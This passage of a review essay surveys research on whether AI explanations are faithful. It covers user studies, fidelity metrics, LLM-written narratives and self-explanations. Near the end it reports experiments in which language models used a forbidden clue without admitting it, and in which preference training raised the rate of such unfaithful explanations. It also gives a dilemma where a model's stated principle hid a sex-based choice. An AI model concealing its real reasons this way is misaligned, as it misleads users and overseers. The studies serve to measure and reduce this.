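| Alufaisan and Marusich | No conclusive gain beyond the prediction | No significant change in telling right from wrong outputs |
| Silva and colleagues (2022) | No significant difference between the eight groups | No significant difference in accepting wrong advice |

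The 2022 study found that the type of explanation affected participants' ratings, but it found no difference in their behaviour. On a questionnaire about how understandable and usable the assistant's answers were, counterfactual explanations averaged 177 points, no explanation 158, and lists of answer probabilities 145. Each group had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences in behaviour.

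Explanations can increase overreliance, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which they reduced it or improved decisions. The effect probably depends largely on whether the explanation contains something the person can check.

None of the three studies in the table compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Silva and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, so there was no model for them to be faithful to. According to Baer and colleagues, three other teams compared correct explanations with deliberately incorrect ones. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds and found that incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people classified architectural styles, and the participants also did worse when they later worked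 alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

Incorrect explanations can clearly do harm, but these experiments provide limited evidence about fidelity. Their incorrect explanations did not fit the picture or puzzle in front of the participants, such as an explanation citing red feathers on a brown bird. The experiments did not test explanations that fit the picture but misdescribe the model.

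### Wrong turns with a preferred explanation

People may also prefer explanations that make them worse at catching errors. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured preference and overreliance in the same participants, who directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a map of important features in the scene, or a decision tree.

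About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers taught participants to recognise these by an irrelevant reason in the explanation, such as the weather. This made errors easier to catch, since people knew in advance what a bad reason looked like and every wrong suggestion came with one.

In the 30-participant study in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people preferred explanations in sentences to feature maps, and feature maps to decision trees. They also accepted significantly less wrong advice with sentences than with feature maps. But decision trees led to the fewest consecutive mistakes, perhaps because they made it easier to see what had gone wrong.

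Individual preferences were a poorer guide to performance. Participants who favoured one type of explanation did not perform best with it. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, an early report on 17 participants, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) noted that several people performed worst with the type they preferred. More than a quarter of participants did at least as well with another type as with sentences.

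The researchers then gave 60 people an assistant that chose the type of explanation for them. One version followed their preferences. A balanced version did so only when it expected them to take the right turn, and otherwise favoured the type with which they had made fewer mistakes. With the first version, participants accepted significantly more wrong advice and took more unnecessary steps. They gave its explanations more positive feedback during the drive, but seemed to rate it lower afterwards.

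This is the most direct evidence that explanations people find satisfying can make them worse at catching errors, but it is limited. Each participant compared the balanced version with one of four alternatives, so each comparison had only about 15 people. Predicting a mistake for the balanced version also required information about the correct turn, and an assistant with that information could suggest the correct turn instead. The researchers varied the form of the explanations, not their fidelity, so the result does not show that people would do better with a faithful explanation they dislike.

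### Whether a higher fidelity score helps

If fidelity makes explanations useful, people should perform better with explanations that score higher on fidelity tests. Baer and colleagues review three studies that looked for this correlation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people and a model classified images together. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmaps marked the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise the objects without help.

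Colin and colleagues (2022) removed that shortcut by asking people to predict a model's output instead of the right answer. They also found no clear link between fidelity scores and how well people did, and on some datasets people did worse with the explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap and found that which one was best depended on whether they were judged by automatic scores, people's ratings or people's performance.

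These results give reason not to treat a fidelity score as a measure of usefulness, but they do not show that fidelity is useless. The methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked and how complicated they were, and their fidelity scores were often close together. With only three methods, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six.

To isolate the effect of fidelity, Baer and colleagues varied nothing else. They simulated the data and the classifier, so they knew which part of each input determined the output. Their 200 participants saw line graphs, each with a highlighted section, and predicted whether the classifier would label each graph A or B. The highlighting overlapped the decisive section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the labels of another 20 without it.

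People predicted the classifier's behavior less accurately when explanation fidelity was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Fidelity therefore affects understanding, but a small increase in a fidelity score may not improve it. The percentages refer to overlap on a graph, so they do not imply that a surrogate with 85% agreement is good enough.

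Some participants worked out the pattern and others didn't, a split that the averages don't show. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number who worked it out, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfectly faithful highlighting, only some people predicted well above chance. If half the group works out the pattern and is right 95% of the time, while the other half guesses and is right 50% of the time, average accuracy is 72.5%, although hardly anyone performs at that level.

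Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. A loan officer who feels she understands a model may therefore be wrong about it, particularly if its explanations are unfaithful.

This is the best-controlled test of fidelity so far, but it is about predicting a model's output rather than catching its errors. The task had no correct answers, so the simulated classifier could not be wrong.

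### Choosing an explanation for the task

Auditors and applicants ask different questions about a model, so they may need explanations with different properties. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) proposes using simulation first to find the right properties, because testing every combination on people would cost too much.

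The researchers simulate a user with a small decision tree that learns a task from a few examples and explanations. They optimise attributions for different properties, see which ones help the simulated user most, and then test the promising ones on people. One attribution is optimised only to be as faithful as possible near the case being explained. The others are sparse (they use few features), robust (they change little between similar cases), or both, and are as faithful as the researchers can make them within those constraints.

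Three tasks used imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a model's output, predicted how the output would change if one feature changed, or decided whether the model had used a forbidden feature.

The task closest to catching errors was deciding whether the model used a forbidden feature, and faithful attributions beat all three alternatives on it. The forbidden feature often had a small effect, which a sparse attribution could leave out. A compliance officer looking for a postcode penalty likewise needs an explanation that includes small penalties. Such an explanation helps her because she already knows which feature to look for, as with the tag in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

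In the simulation, robust attributions did better than faithful ones for questions about changes. Among all participants, robust attributions were significantly better only than sparse ones, but among the better-performing half they were also better than faithful ones.

An invented example shows how a less faithful explanation could be better here. Suppose an applicant's approval score depends on her savings x, in units of 10,000 euros, as

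s(x) = x + 0.2 sin(20x).

The score rises with savings overall but has small ripples. If she has about 1,570 euros saved, the slope is −3 per 10,000 euros, so a locally faithful attribution implies that saving more would lower her score. In fact, another 10,000 euros would raise it by about 0.82. A robust attribution that reports the overall slope of 1 predicts a rise of 1, which is nearly right.

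Which attribution is more faithful depends on the size of the changes the evaluator tests. For a change of 10,000 euros, the robust attribution has an infidelity of about 0.03, compared with 14.6 for the local attribution. For very small changes, the local attribution is more faithful. An apparent conflict between fidelity and usefulness can therefore result from testing fidelity on changes of the wrong size.

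The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Of 17 differences that the simulation predicted, seven held across all participants and 13 held across the better-performing half. The second figure overstates the support because the researchers selected that half by their scores on the same questions. The groups had a median of ten people, and the researchers chose some of the questions because the simulated user had answered them correctly only with the attribution that worked better in the simulation. No result significantly contradicted the simulation, so it may be a reasonable way to decide what to test on people.

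### When a distortion is justified

In *SIDEs* (2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an explanation need not be strictly faithful to be good, because successful science often relies on deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect the result, and ignoring them makes it easier to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

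Other distortions mislead. In 2021, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. On one influential view, which Sullivan applies to explanations, an idealization is acceptable only if what it distorts makes no difference to the outcome.

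She suggests possible tests for this. One requires the explanation to reproduce every output of the target model, which few surrogates can do. Another, called elimination, checks the features that an explanation leaves out. If h is the target model, X the full set of features and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the test requires

h(X without Y) = h(X) for every subset Y of I.

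In the earlier loan example, a notice that cites only the postcode fails this test. Replacing the applicant's debts, income or credit history one at a time doesn't change the refusal, but replacing her debts and income together lowers the score from 20 to 5, and the lender would approve her. A notice that leaves out only her credit history passes, because replacing it lowers the score only to 19.

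But the shorter notice might help her more in an appeal, since her postcode is the only detail that would reverse the decision on its own. Sullivan's framework allows for this because it requires evaluators to decide what an explanation is for before they choose a test. It also requires them to check that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

Advising a refused applicant has a different purpose from explaining the refusal. If the main reason was something she cannot change, such as her gender, Sullivan would allow advice that leaves it out, as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason for the decision. But the advice must still work, and telling the applicant in the loan example to pay off her debts would not, because the lender would refuse her again.

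Sullivan found that popular attribution and counterfactual methods often fail by these standards. In 2024, she knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. She suggests that engineers use several imperfect explanations together, since each may reveal what another hides. But there is no agreed way to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can confuse users who aren't engineers.

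To show that making an explanation less faithful serves its purpose, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a faithful or simplified explanation and measure how well they do the intended task. If the task is reviewing a model's decisions, they should report results separately for right and wrong outputs. Higher satisfaction or overall accuracy would not be enough, because accuracy can rise while people miss more errors, and satisfaction doesn't measure how well they do the task. Nofshin and colleagues' test of questions about changes comes close to this design, but its participants did not have to catch a model's mistakes.

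## Explanations written by language models

Many loan applicants would struggle to read a list of feature scores, so a lender can have a language model, a program that produces text, turn the list into a paragraph for them. Or the language model can assess the application itself and explain its own answer. The two paragraphs may read alike, but they need different fidelity tests. In the first case, the paragraph should match the scores, and the scores should match the lender's model. In the second, the paragraph should directly match whatever led the language model to its answer.

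### Putting an attribution into words

Researchers use the term "narrative" for a paragraph based on an attribution. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives the example of an applicant refused credit because of a predicted 70% risk. The main reason given in the narrative is the length of the loan, which is 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants.

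*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) tests such narratives by having a second language model extract each feature's rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), and the person's value for it. A program then compares these with the original SHAP table and calculates the share that match. If a narrative covers four features and its only error is swapping the top two, its rank agreement is 0.5 and its sign agreement is 1.

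On this test, four language models from 2024 each gave at least 96% of the signs and values correctly across 60 narratives, although they made more mistakes with ranks. The researchers then reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the table before giving it to the language models. The altered table might show, for example, that scoring five goals hurt a football team's chance of an award. If the language models had followed this table as closely as the original, only about 4% of the signs in their narratives would have matched the original, but between 15% and 31% did. The language models had apparently replaced many implausible claims with plausible ones.

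This is a serious problem when the target model is wrong. Suppose a fault in a lender's model makes a higher income count against applicants. SHAP might show this correctly, but the narrative could still say that an applicant's income helped her, which would hide the evidence of the fault from her.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens, because its tables were absurd throughout, while a real model may have only one odd feature. The extracting model may also have misread some implausible signs as plausible ones. The researchers checked that it found at least one error in every faulty narrative, but not that it read every sign correctly.

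Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in more recent narratives too. They had five language models write narratives for people with unfavourable predictions about credit, education or employment. Certain feature values triggered the false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less faithful narratives. Using a more faithful language model removed this inequality.

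A lender can also check narratives automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that compares each narrative with the SHAP table and returns any errors in rank, sign or value for correction. But this only makes the narrative match the table. In the earlier loan example, a narrative that repeated one of the rival attributions and ranked the applicant's debts first would pass every check, even though only a different postcode would have reversed the refusal.

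*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests an explanation against the target model. Another language model reads an input, the target model's output and the explanation, then predicts the target's outputs on new inputs. The explanation scores higher the more often these predictions are right. Asking a language model to rate fidelity directly works much worse. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), such ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations had a correlation of −0.127 with a deletion-type test.

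### When a language model explains its own answer

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. An evaluator can test it by changing an input that the explanation mentions, or one that it omits, and running the model again. For example, if a model refuses an applicant and cites her debts, the evaluator can change the debts and check whether the model still refuses her.

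| Change to the application | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts, which the explanation names | Her debts probably mattered | The stated reason may be false |
| Her postcode, which it omits | The explanation probably left out a reason | No sign of an omission |

The results are only probable because inputs can interact, as the applicant's debts and income did in the earlier example. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises existing fidelity tests for overlooking this. If a language model refuses an application on 90% of runs, two runs on the same application will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An evaluator who runs each version of the application only once could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the postcode.

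Researchers have developed several tests of explanation fidelity. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether a model's explanation mentions the concepts that most affect its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has language models edit an input so that their own answer should change, then checks whether it does. It separately measures how much the edits overlap with words that people marked as important, which is closer to a measure of plausibility. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions about fidelity can vary across tasks and models as a result.

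Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has made 30% of the possible improvement, so the score is 0.3. Like most of the fidelity scores described earlier, this one doesn't use the true answer.

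The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including medical records and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that another model could not supply.

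Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

People may gain less from self-explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the accuracy gain scores about 0.05. The two studies used different models and questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the participants' confidence clearly rose out of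 proportion to their accuracy.

### Eight people and 9,600 ratings

Umair Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, tested whether people can tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Eight participants each rated explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions:

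- the label from BERT, a language model used here as a classifier, with no explanation
- an explanation written by GPT on its own
- an explanation written by GPT after receiving BERT's label
- an explanation written by GPT with the help of SHAP scores for each word

Participants gave 9,600 ratings of plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. All three kinds of GPT text scored significantly higher than the bare label on every scale. Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points, but did not make participants better at recognising which explanations were faithful by the thesis's standard. The correlation between that standard and their ratings was close to zero.

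Aziz concludes that fluent writing strongly influences credibility, even when an explanation is unfaithful. This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It compared GPT's explanations with a label given without reasons, so the higher ratings could be due to having reasons and not to how well GPT wrote them. It also measured faithfulness by agreement with words that human annotators had marked, which does not test what BERT or GPT relied on.

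A comparison based only on whether the classification was right found that participants trusted wrong classifications 96% to 98% as much as right ones. If right ones had an average rating of 4, for example, wrong ones would average about 3.9. But even thousands of ratings from eight people are weak evidence of how others would respond, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

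In a larger experiment on how people use written explanations, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether deliberately difficult claims, such as "The Bee Gees went on tour eleven times", were true. Each of the five groups of 16 people had a different kind of help, and each person judged 20 claims. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict.

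| Help given | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation gave the same wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had no help. Readers often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself.

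This overreliance does not show in overall accuracy. People who read explanations were right on 74% of claims, compared with 73% for people who read passages, and took less than half the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would give better overall accuracy than passages whenever ChatGPT was right on more than about 70%.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. It also didn't measure fidelity. The arguments for both sides reduced overreliance even though ChatGPT wrote them on request and neither had to describe how it would have decided, so explanations don't have to be faithful to have this effect. But these arguments also made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right.

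Longer explanations can also make an answer more credible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Some participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had only about nine words, such as a statement that the model was somewhat sure of its answer.

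Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements of confidence, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference.

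The probabilities that the language models assigned to their answers were a better guide to their reliability than their explanations were. On the same scale, the probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59. In a simulation, the researchers kept only the cases where the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, people judged the model's answers better but did no better on the multiple-choice questions themselves, perhaps because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer once they doubted the model's.

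### Fidelity and preference on the same text

In studies of preference, users consistently favour written explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people judging fake reviews rated explanations written by a language model above highlighted words on all six measures, including satisfaction and ease of understanding. But Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues noted in 2024 that user surveys of narrative explanations had measured preference and not fidelity.

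Among recent studies, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both explanation fidelity and user preference. A film recommender produced a path linking each user to a film, such as a genre the user had watched before. A language model then wrote explanations from 18 prompts, 11 of which left out this path, so the explanations from those 11 could match the recommender's actual reason only by chance. When 216 participants rated a selection of the explanations, neither they nor the language models acting as judges could reliably detect false content, so a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation is true. The study concerns recommendations, which are a matter of taste, so it does not show what people prefer when a system makes a mistake.

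*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people gave higher ratings to reasoning that led other language models to the same answer. This result is tentative because it rests on only four combinations of models. It also doesn't test fidelity, because a good argument might lead every model to the same answer without describing how any of them first reached it.

As with attributions, none of these studies asked people to choose between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same error.

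### Training on human ratings

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. People compare responses, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This could favour plausible explanations over faithful ones in four steps:

1. Raters see the explanation but not the computation that produced the answer. They must therefore give two identical texts the same rating, even if one is faithful and the other isn't.
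2. Their ratings can reward fidelity only through something visible in the text. Length, a confident tone and sensible reasons are all visible.
3. The reward model learns to score these visible qualities.
4. When the true reason looks bad, such as a postcode, an explanation that cites debts instead scores higher, and training makes such explanations more common.

Selection could turn even a weak tendency to give false reasons into a strong one. Suppose a language model gives a false but sensible reason in one of every ten attempts, and the reward model always scores such reasons highest. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts would then select a false reason 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

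The first step follows from what raters can see. For the second step, Steyvers and colleagues' result on length is direct evidence about people, though they measured confidence in answers rather than ratings used for training. For the third, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a reward model may learn to use length to predict preference.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested the last step in two artificial settings. In one, a language model solved maths problems with a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, the model was told to avoid stereotypes and chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession. The explanation was the reasoning in the model's response, which users could read.

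On the maths problems, picking the highest-reward response out of 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but lowered the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that openly broke the instruction, so responses that used the solution without mentioning it scored highest.

The researchers then trained the language model on the preferences of two reward models. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the forbidden clue and the answer was correct or stereotypical only when the clue was present. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations. "Single" uses the language model's most likely response, and "majority" uses the most common of 16 answers.

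| Setting | Before training | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, single | 24.8 | 25.7 | 27.2 |
| Maths, majority | 27.2 | 34.0 | 33.9 |
| Pronouns, single | 13.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Pronouns, majority | 14.1 | 9.8 | 25.0 |

The rate rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell in two, so the effect depends on the reward model and the task. Some explanations may also have been counted as unfaithful because the answers were unstable. Before training, removing the solution lowered single-response accuracy by 18.1 points, yet 24.8% of answers were right only with the solution and did not acknowledge it. At least 6.7% of answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right when the solution was removed, and help from the solution cannot explain those changes.

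Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model the information it lacked. When removing the clue changed an answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the answer had relied on the clue. This lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. The rate fell most in the pronoun task, from 25.0% to 7.5%, and changed little in the maths task. The method requires someone to know in advance which clue to remove, so it would not reveal a postcode rule that nobody suspected.

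These experiments show that preference training can make explanations less faithful when the prompt forbids a useful clue. They used fairly small language models, with reward models in place of live human raters. The claim that ordinary human ratings have had the same effect on commercial systems' explanations is still an inference, as is the postcode example in the fourth step.

Mayne and colleagues' results count somewhat against the most pessimistic version of this inference. If training mainly taught language models to hide social bias, explanations should be especially misleading when a person's sex, race or age changes. In the income task, changing these made little difference to the risk of a highly misleading explanation, while changing education raised it by about 40%. But the study did not compare the same models before and after preference training, so it cannot show whether that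 training made their explanations more or less faithful.

Language models can also be trained directly for fidelity. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were probably faithful, then trained language models on them. This generally improved fidelity, with some evidence that the improvement carried over to longer explanations and new classification tasks. The researchers left open whether people would find these explanations more useful.
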